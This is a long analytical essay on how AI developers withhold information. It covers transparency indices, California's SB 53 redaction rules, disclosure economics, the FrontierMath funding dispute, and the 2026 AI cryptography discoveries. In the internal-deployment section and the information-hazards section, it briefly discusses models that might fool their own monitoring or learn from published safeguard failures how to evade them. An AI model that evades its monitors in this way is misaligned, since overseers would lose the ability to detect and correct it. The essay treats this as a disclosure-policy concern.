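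Only part of the fall came from companies publishing less. The researchers also replaced many indicators and made others harder to meet, according to the project's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Companies cooperated less too. In 2024, 74% of those approached agreed to submit a report on themselves, compared with 30% in 2025. Google, OpenAI and Meta submitted reports in 2025, but the researchers had to compile the ones on Anthropic and xAI themselves, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Since companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher, the index partly measures willingness to take part. Some companies did disclose less, though. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its computing power and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

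The companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, how people use their models and the effects of that use. Google, OpenAI and xAI were among six companies that earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. The researchers found that developers usually published safety test results, but often with too little detail about their methods for anyone to repeat the tests.

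The index gives one point for disclosing water use and one for disclosing risk thresholds, so a low total does not mean that a company is hiding dangers. One of the more telling gaps for judging honesty is the overlap between training data and test questions, which no company disclosed adequately. A model that saw the questions during training may simply remember the answers, so a high score is then weak evidence of ability. Trade secrecy seems a poor excuse, because a rival would learn almost nothing about how to build a better model from "about 3% of the test questions appeared in the training data." IBM's score of 95 also suggests that a company can publish a great deal and stay in business, although IBM sells mainly to other businesses and is not racing to build the most capable model, so it probably has less to lose.

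### Redactions under California law

California's SB 53 lets developers redact parts of the safety documents it requires them to publish (AGORA's archive copy of the act, *California SB 53 September 2025*). Redactions must be necessary to protect the developer's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. In the published version, the developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

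The duty to describe a redaction lets readers see that something was left out. A useful note might read, "We removed two pages on how our software detects misuse, because attackers could use them to avoid it." A reader can then ask whether two pages seems like a lot, and whether someone else should check them. "We removed confidential business information" would be much less helpful. The duty to keep the original text lets investigators compare it with the published version if a dispute arises. But the act does not require anyone to approve a redaction in advance. Anthropic's own rules for redacting outside reviewers' reports go beyond what the act requires.

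The rule also does not cover details left out of summaries. For each new model, a large developer has to publish only summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. Leaving out a detail is not a redaction, so the developer does not have to disclose the omission. The act's ban on misleading statements still applies, but it helps only if the omission makes the summary misleading and somebody finds out.

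Martinez (2025) points out in the *American University Business Law Review* that SB 53 allows developers to redact their own trade secrets but does not mention anyone else's. Suppose a developer has licensed medical records from a hospital group and promised to keep the terms secret. Confidentiality agreements usually allow disclosures that the law requires, but some disclosures under SB 53 are discretionary and probably not covered by that exception. The developer could argue that federal or state law requires it to protect the hospital group's secrets. Martinez finds it uncertain which justifications would suffice and how much a developer would have to redact.

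### Models that only the developer uses

Outsiders know least about models that developers use for their own work, such as writing code, running experiments and producing training data for later models. Under SB 53, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to the AGORA text, so officials may learn about a risk that the public never hears of.

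In Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, the proposal is for companies to report on the capabilities of these models, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who is in charge of them. The questions are fairly specific. For instance, do the models usually work without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days? Has the company tried to get a model to fool its own monitoring system? The researchers suggest a report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. They would give priority to four questions:

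- What worrying behaviour does the company watch for in its models, and what will it do if it sees some?
- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models in areas that matter for safety?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the systems that train frontier models does a human expert review, and how?

Developers could object that the answers would reveal how they divide their computing power between research and customers, or new ways of using AI in research. Rivals that saw a company shift computing power towards internal research might speed up their own. Details of a monitoring system could also help an attacker or a misbehaving model evade it. To address these objections, Charnock and colleagues propose giving the public a general account, sometimes after a delay, and giving regulators and independent evaluators the sensitive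 details in confidence. Some companies already publish such information. Anthropic reported that staff using its Mythos Preview model felt, on average, about four times as productive, and OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents.

Developers may also fear that their answers would look bad. Charnock and colleagues accept that their proposal cannot fully remove this fear, since a regulator may be as unimpressed as the public. On Bok's view, the fear should carry little weight, because an embarrassing answer about weak safeguards is information about a risk to others. In practice, however, a company that expects to publish what it finds may investigate less thoroughly.

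The researchers acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify such reports, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could be used against them later. That seems optimistic, since Anthropic's August 2026 statement that AI was not yet doubling the pace of its research was also part of a written record, and the public learned of the company's franker private wording only because METR had read it. Confidential reporting has a similar weakness, because the public learns very little from an evaluator who publishes nothing. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct information into private disclosure, which cannot by itself produce the trust and accountability that public disclosure does.

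### What silence reveals

Economists have studied what outsiders should conclude when a company stays silent. Suppose many developers have each tested a model, and their results are spread evenly from 0, the worst evidence of safety, to 1, the best. Each developer can publish its result or stay silent, but it cannot fake the result, and publishing costs nothing. Outsiders assume that a silent developer has the average result of all silent developers.

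Suppose companies' results are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with higher being better. If every company stayed silent, outsiders would assume each had the average result, 0.5, so any company with a better result would gain by publishing it. Once they had, the silent companies would average 0.25, and those between 0.25 and 0.5 would want to publish too. The average would then fall to 0.125, and so on, until only a company with a result of 0 had nothing to gain by publishing. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published versions of this argument in 1981. Economists call the process unravelling, and it implies that outsiders should assume a silent company has the worst possible result.

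Real companies have other reasons for silence, the simplest being that publishing is costly. Robert Verrecchia added a disclosure cost, *c*, to the model in 1983. Here it can represent the commercial damage from letting rivals read the evidence. A company with result *q* now ends up with *q* − *c* if it publishes and the average result of the silent companies if it doesn't.

Somewhere there is a result *t* at which a company does equally well either way. Companies below *t* stay silent. Since their results are spread evenly between 0 and *t*, they average *t*/2. At the threshold the two options are equal, so:

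*t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*

With a secrecy cost of 0.2, the threshold is 0.4. So 40% of companies stay silent, and outsiders assume that each of them has a result of 0.2. If a company with a result of 0.3 published, it would be left with only 0.1 after the cost, which is less than the 0.2 outsiders already assume. So it stays silent, and outsiders think its evidence is worse than it is. A company with a result of 0.05 also stays silent, and outsiders think its evidence is four times as good as it is.

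Legitimate secrecy can therefore also hide bad news. Half of the silent companies, those between 0.2 and 0.4, would gain by publishing if it didn't also help their rivals. The other half benefit from silence because outsiders guess that their results are better than they are. Both can say that they are protecting trade secrets, and both are right that publishing would help their rivals. An outsider who believes the explanation is sincere still can't tell which half a company belongs to. Outsiders underestimate the silent companies with decent results because the bad ones lower the guess for the whole group.

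Confidential review can lead more companies to disclose, because they lose less by doing so. Suppose a reviewer reads the evidence privately and publishes only an overall judgement, which cuts *c* from 0.2 to 0.05. The threshold for disclosure falls to 0.1. Companies with results between 0.1 and 0.4 now come forward, and outsiders assume a result of 0.05 for those that stay silent. A company whose result really is 0.05 no longer looks better than it is because companies with stronger results are also silent. If people believe the reviewer and every company can use the review, a developer that refuses review has a much weaker excuse for its silence than one that refuses only to publish.

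Companies may also be silent because they have nothing to report. In Ronald Dye's 1985 model of this, publishing is free, but only some companies have evidence, and the others cannot prove that they have none. Suppose the chance of having evidence is 0.75. Among 12 typical companies, 3 have no evidence, and their models would average 0.5 if tested. The other 9 have results spread evenly between 0 and 1. If those with results below 1/3 stay silent, they add 3 silent companies with an average of 1/6. The 6 silent companies together average 1/3, so a company with a result of 1/3 would be indifferent between publishing and staying silent.

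For any probability *p* of having evidence, the threshold *t* has to equal the average of the whole silent group:

*t* = [(1 − *p*) × ½ + *pt* × *t*/2] ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *pt*]

Multiplying out gives *pt*² + 2(1 − *p*)*t* − (1 − *p*) = 0. With *p* = 0.75 this becomes 3*t*² + 2*t* − 1 = 0, which factors as (3*t* − 1)(*t* + 1) = 0. The only solution between 0 and 1 is *t* = 1/3.

| Situation | Companies with evidence stay silent below | Average for all silent companies |
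|---|---|---|
| Everyone has evidence, publishing is free | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone has evidence, secrecy cost of 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Everyone has evidence, secrecy cost of 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 75% have evidence, publishing is free | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 50% have evidence, publishing is free | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The last row gives some support to the worry that disclosure discourages testing. If fewer companies test their models, outsiders have less reason to take silence as a sign of bad results, because a silent company is more likely to have never run the tests. A developer with weak safeguards might then do best not to test them. Requiring companies to run certain tests, or at least to say whether they have run them, would remove that advantage without forcing them to publish trade secrets.

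Dye's numbers also apply when companies have evidence but have signed contracts that forbid them to disclose it. If a quarter of companies have such contracts, regardless of how good their results are, the threshold is again 1/3. Half of the silent companies are then keeping to their contracts, and the other half are hiding poor results.

These models simplify a great deal. Real companies have many results and can publish the best few, as Meta did with its leaderboard score. They can also make claims that nobody can verify, so a company with bad evidence doesn't need to stay silent. The thresholds are therefore illustrations, and nobody should use them to estimate the safety of an actual AI model. Despite these simplifications, the general conclusion holds that when a company has a good reason for secrecy, its silence is weaker evidence of bad results but usually still some evidence.

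### Whether people read silence correctly

All of the models also assume that the audience is suspicious enough of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this assumption in the laboratory. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. The sender earned more when the guess was high, and the receiver earned more when it was accurate. If unravelling worked, senders with any number above 1 would gain by revealing it, and receivers would treat silence as a 1.

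Senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, but many receivers were not sceptical enough and guessed too high when the sender said nothing. Senders therefore benefited from withholding unfavourable numbers. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. In the earlier model with free disclosure, if outsiders rated every silent company at 0.3, all companies below 0.3 would stay silent, and outsiders would rate them at twice their true average.

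Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when receivers did not get repeated feedback on their guesses. People who play many rounds and see the hidden number after each one can learn what silence usually means, but someone who reads an AI system card may never learn what it left out. The game was artificial, though, and a professional evaluator who reads system cards should be harder to fool than a laboratory volunteer, so the finding is probably a better guide to the general public and busy legislators. A column about this research on the economics site VoxEU concluded that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". A note that marks each redaction helps with this, because people can hardly be suspicious of an omission they haven't noticed.

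### The FrontierMath contract

The research organisation Epoch AI worked with more than 60 mathematicians to create FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch announced it in November 2024 and kept nearly all of the problems unpublished so that developers could not train their models on the answers. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored 25.2%, up from a previous best of 2.0% (The Decoder, *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*). On the same day, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its support in a new version of its paper, though earlier versions had not mentioned the company.

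In January 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many contributors had not known about the funding. They had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and most had apparently assumed that only Epoch would have them. The post also quoted a news report's explanation that the problems were unpublished "so that AI companies can't train against it".

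Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied under the post that this had been a mistake. He wrote that Epoch's contract "specifically prevented us from disclosing information about the funding source" and OpenAI's access to much of the material. He said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors, and that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. OpenAI staff said the company had not trained on the problems or used them to guide the development of o1 or o3.

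According to Epoch AI's later, fuller account, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finishing and meant to use to test models independently. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to announce the company's involvement publicly. It asked before the November launch but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract had never stopped Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was paying for the work, but Epoch told only some of them.

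The contract therefore explains only part of the silence. Epoch could not name OpenAI, but it could have said, "An AI company has funded this benchmark, and we are not free to name it." Contributors could then have asked whether the sponsor would see their work, and decided whether to take part. OpenAI could have let Epoch name it in November, or waited to advertise its score until readers knew about its access to the problems. OpenAI may have had a commercial reason to hide its investment in mathematics from rivals, but that reason had largely gone by the time it announced the result. Even then, neither party explained OpenAI's ownership and access until people complained.

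The hidden facts were clearly material, because a company that can run a test whenever it likes can use it to choose between versions of a model, even if it never trains on the problems. That does not show that OpenAI did so or that the o3 score was wrong, and Epoch's lead mathematician said he personally believed the score was legitimate. But the silence left contributors and readers with a false belief about who could see the problems. Withholding information is deceptive opacity when it creates or sustains a false belief about something material, even if nobody planned to deceive.

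Most readers could not have inferred anything from Epoch's silence, because they did not know there was a question to ask. One commenter on the LessWrong post suggested regularly asking Epoch whether it had any undisclosed funders and letting it answer "yes", "no" or "can't reply". A contract could have stayed secret under this arrangement, but a refusal to answer would have warned contributors. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose sponsorship publicly. The statistics site Our World in Data now tells readers of its FrontierMath chart that OpenAI funded the benchmark and that OpenAI's own models are among those tested on it.

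## Withholding information because it is dangerous

If a developer finds that its model can explain how to make a nerve agent, it should tell the public about the finding and keep the explanation to itself. This secrecy is easier to defend than commercial secrecy, which mainly protects the company, because it protects the public. It is also easy to abuse, because the proof an outsider would ask for is the information that is too dangerous to publish.

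In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He called the genome of a lethal virus a data hazard because someone could use the sequence directly. The idea that nuclear fission might power a bomb was an idea hazard even before anyone had a design. Pointing to facts that are already public can create an attention hazard, since an attacker may not know which facts are useful. Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote in a 1999 memo that his side had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies repeatedly expressed concern about how easy they were to make.

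A company that removes the technical details from a report deals with the data hazard but may leave the other two. Criminals who read "Our model has found a cheap way to do this, and we won't say how" still learn that a cheap way exists. Bostrom did not argue for secrecy in general, however. He suggested that norms of truthful reporting are fragile, and that people who allow themselves convenient exceptions may erode those norms.

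A published account of how a safeguard fails could also teach a future model to get around it, because developers train models on text from the web. Anthropic withheld details of safeguard weaknesses from its August 2026 risk report partly to keep them out of training data. This risk is a reason to keep such details off the open web, but not to withhold them from a reviewer who reads them on a secure computer. It also doesn't excuse a company from its separate duty to report its own failures.

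### Coordinated disclosure

Computer security researchers have dealt with hazardous information for decades. If a researcher finds a flaw in a web browser and publishes it at once, she warns users but also helps criminals exploit it before a fix exists. If she keeps quiet, users remain exposed to anyone else who finds it. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, she reports the flaw privately to the browser's maker and publishes the details once a fix is out or a deadline has passed.

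Without a deadline, a software maker can leave a reported flaw unfixed indefinitely. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. If they release a fix in time, the team normally waits another 30 days so that users can install it. In 2025 the team also began making an announcement about a week after it reports a flaw. The announcement names the affected product and the date the deadline expires, but leaves out technical details.

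In 2008 Dan Kaminsky used most of the options between full publication and silence to disclose a serious flaw in the domain name system, which works as the internet's address book. He first briefed the people who could fix it, and the major software makers secretly prepared fixes for release on the same day in July. He then announced that the flaw existed and what it put at risk, but saved the method to present at a conference about a month later. He asked other researchers not to speculate in the meantime. Within two weeks one of them had publicly guessed how the flaw worked, and a security company that knew the details accidentally confirmed it.

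Each of those steps has a drawback. A private briefing helps only the people briefed, and each extra person could leak the secret. Announcing that a problem exists lets everyone prepare, but it also prompts clever people to guess what the problem is. If a developer publishes its conclusions without its methods, readers learn about the risk but can't check the claim. Delaying disclosure leaves people exposed to anyone who already has the information.

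Coordinated disclosure also assumes that somebody can issue a fix within weeks or months, which nobody can do to protect the human body from a new toxin. When a weakness is in mathematics that millions of systems use, replacing it may take years, and the finder has to decide how much to say in the meantime.

### Why a justified delay expires

A secret protects people only while nobody else has found it. Suppose other people have a 5% chance of finding it independently in any given month. The chance that it survives one month is 0.95, and the chance that it survives *n* months is 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times. So the chance that someone else has it after *n* months is:

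1 − 0.95ⁿ

After 6 months this is about 26%, and after 24 months about 71%. It passes one half during the fourteenth month. The result depends heavily on the monthly rate, which nobody can measure directly:

| Chance of independent discovery each month | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11% | 22% | 38% |
| 5% | 26% | 46% | 71% |
| 10% | 47% | 72% | 92% |

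At the 5% rate, a six-month delay is easy to justify if defenders spend those months installing a fix, because the secret will probably hold and there will be less left to attack by the end. It is much harder for a company to justify saying nothing for two years with no fix under way. By then there is a 71% chance that someone else knows, and the people at risk don't know that they need to protect themselves.

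The formula leaves out leaks, which shorten the life of a secret. It also counts every independent discovery, even one made by a harmless academic. Its constant rate of discovery probably overstates how long an AI company's secret will last, because the models that outsiders can use keep improving. A discovery that needs an unreleased model today may need only a public one next year. A decision to withhold is therefore worth reviewing when a rival releases a stronger model, as well as on scheduled dates.

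### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose. The company warned that people might use such models to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online or mass-produce spam and abuse. It also withheld the training data and training code, but published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model. It called this an experiment in responsible disclosure and said it was not sure the decision was right.

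OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. That month two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own model of the same size as the full GPT-2, which they estimated took about $50,000 of cloud computing to train. So the secret lasted roughly six months, although most groups that could have released a replica sooner chose not to.

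The delay gave researchers time to study misuse. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for their ideologies, and OpenAI worked on software to detect the model's writing. When OpenAI released the full version, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That could mean the delay had worked or the model had never been very dangerous. The second explanation looks more likely, because no surge in GPT-2 propaganda followed the full release.

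Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, partly because journalists had tried the model before most scientists could examine it. Headlines soon called it "too dangerous to release", a stronger claim than any in the company's announcement. OpenAI overestimated the danger, or at least could not show that it was real. But the withholding still counts as confidentiality rather than opacity, because the company told readers what it was withholding and why, and that it might be wrong.

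### Two discoveries in cryptography

Anthropic had an easier decision in July 2026. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how the company's researchers used the model Claude Mythos Preview to attack HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Anthropic could explain both attacks openly because neither affected any system in production.

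Anthropic's next results concerned lattice cryptography, which relies on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Future quantum computers could break much of today's encryption, and the US standards agency NIST chose two lattice systems, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, to help replace it. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on November 16 and published the four papers on November 30. One paper contained a new quantum attack on the mathematics behind both standards. The other three strengthened confidence in a slower kind of lattice system.

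Outside experts could immediately judge how much this mattered. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, published its conclusions the same day. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack needs far more computation than the best known attacks, which nobody is close to being able to carry out. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest version of either standard.

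The attack is interesting because it shows that if designers enlarged one particular dimension of these systems, security would increase much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. The standards keep that dimension fixed at 256 and gain strength in another way. CIRG expected others to improve the attack, but advised everyone to continue moving to the new standards. Publication gave attackers nothing they could use, and it let experts correct rumours, which had circulated for a weekend, that an AI company could break widely used encryption.

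A second case went differently. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies said these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA nevertheless urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The agencies did not say which companies or algorithms were involved, and readers could not tell whether the warning referred to the lattice papers.

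Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cleared up part of the confusion the next day. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, concerned algorithms now in use, and was "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice research. He too saw no immediate threat and did not expect that criminals could exploit it. He would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he referred questions about who made the discovery to the NSA.

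### The joint statement of December 5

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI identified themselves in a joint statement on December 5. They wrote that their researchers had separately found weaknesses "in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models in recent months. The weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, were unrelated to the lattice papers, and were not "an immediate threat to the public".

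The companies had told the US government first. They wrote that they had reported the weaknesses "promptly" and had since consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when. They confirmed that the NSA's announcement had referred to these findings, and supported the agency's call for a faster move to the new standards. They now planned to finish their own move, previously several years away, in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. They had also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and were adding safeguards to stop models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

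OpenAI and Anthropic did not name the affected algorithms. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) points out that they also did not reveal whether the weaknesses only erode some mathematical assumptions or break the systems completely. The companies expressly declined to publish their methods or "exact discovery timelines".

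| | Lattice results | Weaknesses in current cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| First told | Outside cryptographers and the US government | The US government |
| Affected systems named | Yes | No |
| Method published | Yes | No |
| Public assessment | By CIRG, with reasons | By US and UK agencies, without details |

The statement was mostly a good example of confidentiality, because it showed readers that something was missing and still gave them practical advice. Leaving out the dates is harder to justify. An exact timeline might help an adversary estimate how much work the discovery took, but a rough date, such as "we found this in October", would probably have revealed little. Without one, outsiders cannot judge whether the companies really reported the weaknesses promptly.

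The phrase "not an immediate threat" could also mislead. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read once they can, so a medical record sent today could be at risk from an attack that becomes practical in five years. The official messages are consistent, since a distant danger can still require action now. But the companies did not explain this in their statement, and a reader who took it as reassurance might have concluded that there was no hurry.

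People soon began guessing at what the companies had withheld. On December 4 the security blog int08h (2026), in *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked*, pieced together public hints and concluded that the weakness probably affected P-256, a common form of elliptic curve cryptography, which protects web browsing, messaging and digital money. The consultant John D. Cook (2026) posted *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* the next day. *The New York Times* then reported that the weakness was in elliptic curve cryptography. According to the summary of its report in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026), Anthropic had known since at least October and OpenAI replicated the finding in November.

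If those unnamed sources are right, the identity of the affected system stayed out of the press for less than a week after the NSA's announcement. The method, which is more dangerous, apparently remained secret. The dates suggest that it won't stay secret for long, since at a rate of 5% a month, the chance of a second discovery within two months would be only about 10%. One case can't establish a rate, and OpenAI may have heard that there was something to find. But the companies warned that "American labs are not the only research labs", which is a reason to expect that others will find the method soon.

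### Whether to believe a warning without details

A claim that nobody can check is weak evidence, and a company can always say that the proof is too dangerous to show. This objection applies more to some discoveries than to others. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), observed that a complete attack such as the one on HAWK is extremely easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. A partial speed-up is harder to verify, because even if a computer can check a formal proof of it, human experts may still have to check that the theorem means what the company says.

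Sometimes a company can prove that it has an attack without revealing how the attack works. An outsider could generate a key, smaller than those in real use if necessary, and challenge the company to break it. This would reveal which system was weak, so it suits a company that wants to hide only its method. A company can also publish a cryptographic hash (a short digital fingerprint) of its full technical report. Nobody can reconstruct the report from the hash, but once the company publishes the report, anyone can confirm that it had the same text when it published the hash. Anthropic and OpenAI could have used this to let people check their timelines later.

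In December, outsiders had statements from government agencies instead. The NCSC's confirmation makes it very unlikely that the companies invented the discovery, but it provides less evidence of how serious the weakness is. Nor was it fully independent, since the agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, according to Whitehouse. If the NCSC relied on the NSA's analysis, its confirmation adds little to the NSA's.

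Warnings of danger can also serve as advertising, because a company that calls its model too dangerous to release is telling investors that the model is powerful. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing possibly record-breaking public share offerings. It also reported that OpenAI would initially limit the strongest cybersecurity abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers. Such a limit could be both sensible and good for the share price.

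The motive to raise alarm is real, but in December the companies mostly behaved as if they wanted less of it. The government spoke first, and the companies played down the danger in their own statement. They also committed to replacing their cryptography years early, which would waste money if the danger were imaginary. *The Information*, as quoted by int08h, had reported on November 30 that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using its AI on mathematical problems that might break cryptography. A company looking for more such headlines would be unlikely to give that instruction. However, the companies also used the statement to argue against restrictions on cryptographic research by American AI companies, which was clearly in their own interest.

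Secrecy can leave defenders as well as attackers ignorant. In this case the damage was limited, because the remedy is largely the same whichever current algorithm is weak. An engineer who can switch to the post-quantum standards doesn't need to know why the old system fails. The NSA's guidance suggested larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap, but an engineer who can't switch yet, perhaps because she works with ageing hospital equipment, would choose more wisely if she knew which systems to avoid. People who design new systems from elliptic curves are worse off, since they can't tell whether the weakness extends to their own designs.

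Everyone else had to guess what the silence meant. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how cryptocurrencies plunged and cybersecurity shares soared while even experts struggled to judge the threat. An American official told people they did not have to hoard food. The columnist Vegter (2026) argues in *Encryption isn't broken. The way AI labs handled it is* that the scare was overblown. A plain statement on December 2 that the warning had nothing to do with the lattice papers, and that bank accounts were safe, would have prevented some of the alarm without helping an attacker.

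CIRG had asked AI companies to share more, including which systems they tried to attack, which ones resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Publishing failed attacks would help engineers choose between systems. But a list of every system that survived would identify the one that didn't, so a company that has found a weak system can publish the list only when it is ready to name that system.

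The hardest objection is that the developer judges how dangerous its own discovery is, and it gains or loses from that judgement. Handing the decision to a government doesn't remove the problem. The NSA protects American networks but also intercepts foreign communications, and the NCSC is part of GCHQ, the NSA's British equivalent. Both agencies could have uses for a weakness that other countries don't understand. The NSA reportedly exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years, and warned Microsoft only after learning that its tool had been stolen. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, but many computers still lacked it in May, when criminals or spies used the stolen tool in the WannaCry attack, which spread to some 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments.

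The NSA did better in December 2026, when it announced that the weakness existed and told people to replace the affected systems. An agency that wanted to keep exploiting the weakness in secret would be unlikely to do that. Vegter, however, worried more about the NSA's push to control cryptographic research, and in *The New Crypto Wars* the technology analyst Hinchcliffe (2026) opposed "a permanent monopoly over discovery". Their concern is reasonable even if the companies were right to withhold the method, because the officials who helped decide what to disclose can also decide how long the secrecy lasts.

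An independent panel such as CIRG could reduce the conflict of interest by examining the evidence privately and publishing its own view of the danger. The joint statement mentions no such review and gives no date by which the companies or the government will name the affected algorithms or reconsider the secrecy. Project Zero's 90-day deadline would be far too short for replacing much of the internet's cryptography, but the companies could at least have promised a public review once their own systems had moved to the new standards in the first half of 2027.

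## What makes a developer's promise credible

A company that keeps something secret often promises to explain itself later. Developers also promise to test their models, publish the results and hold back anything too dangerous. Outsiders who rely on these promises are taking a risk on what the company will do in a few years, when keeping its word may be far harder than it is today.

### Promises, plans and aspirations

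A promise commits a company to do something ("We will publish a system card with every new model"). A conditional promise takes effect only if a stated condition is met ("If a model can help a beginner make a biological weapon, we will not release it without safeguards"). A plan is what the company currently intends to do ("We expect to publish our framework in the spring"). An aspiration is a goal the company states without committing to any particular step towards it ("We aim to lead the industry in safety").

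A company breaks its word when it misses a promised deadline, but not when it abandons a plan, although it should tell anyone who may be relying on that plan. Almost nothing a company does could break an aspiration. A reader can usually tell whether a statement is a promise, a plan or an aspiration by asking what she would have to observe, and by when, to know that the company had failed.

Many documents mix these types. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised computing power, saying it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. It also planned to share the team's results widely, and its goal was to solve the main technical problems within the same four years. A quick reader could easily think OpenAI had promised all three.

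xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, promised in May 2024 to publish a safety framework by a summit in Paris the following February. What it published that month was a draft that covered only future models, with a note that it planned to release an updated version within three months. The update appeared in August, about three months late. Since xAI had written "plan", it could say that it had not broken its word about the update, and it had openly labelled the first document a draft. But it had promised a framework by February, and a draft that covered none of its existing models barely counts as one.

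The credibility of a conditional promise depends heavily on who decides whether the condition has been met. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project with the right values that comes close to building human-level AI first. The charter says a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Nobody outside OpenAI can say when a rival has reached that point, and OpenAI also judges whether the rival's values are good enough. The promise may be sincere, but it's hard to imagine how outsiders could show that OpenAI had broken it.

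### Why a sincere promise can fail

Suppose a developer sincerely promises to delay any model that fails a certain safety test. The promise helps it hire careful researchers and reassures legislators, and no model is close to failing. Two years later, one fails a week before a rival's launch. The researchers have already joined and the legislators have moved on to other things, so the company has already had most of the benefits of the promise and would now lose ground to its rival by keeping it.

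The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed the problem of time inconsistency in 1977. A plan can be the best one available when it is made but no longer the best when it is time to carry it out, even if nothing unexpected has happened. In one of their examples, a government tries to discourage people from building houses on a flood plain by announcing that it will not build dams to protect them. People know that the government will want to protect the houses once they are there, so they build them anyway, and the government then builds the dams.

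If people expect that a company will later want to break a promise, they will discount it from the start, unless the company can change what it will want to do. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and wants to let his victim go. The victim gladly promises not to identify him, but both know the victim will have no reason to keep quiet once he is free. Schelling suggested that the victim confess to a crime of his own, or commit one in front of the kidnapper. The promise then becomes believable because the kidnapper could expose the victim for breaking it.

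Schelling saw the same logic in company law, writing that "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise". Textbooks list being sued among a corporation's rights, and a corporation without that right would struggle to borrow money because lenders could not enforce repayment in court.

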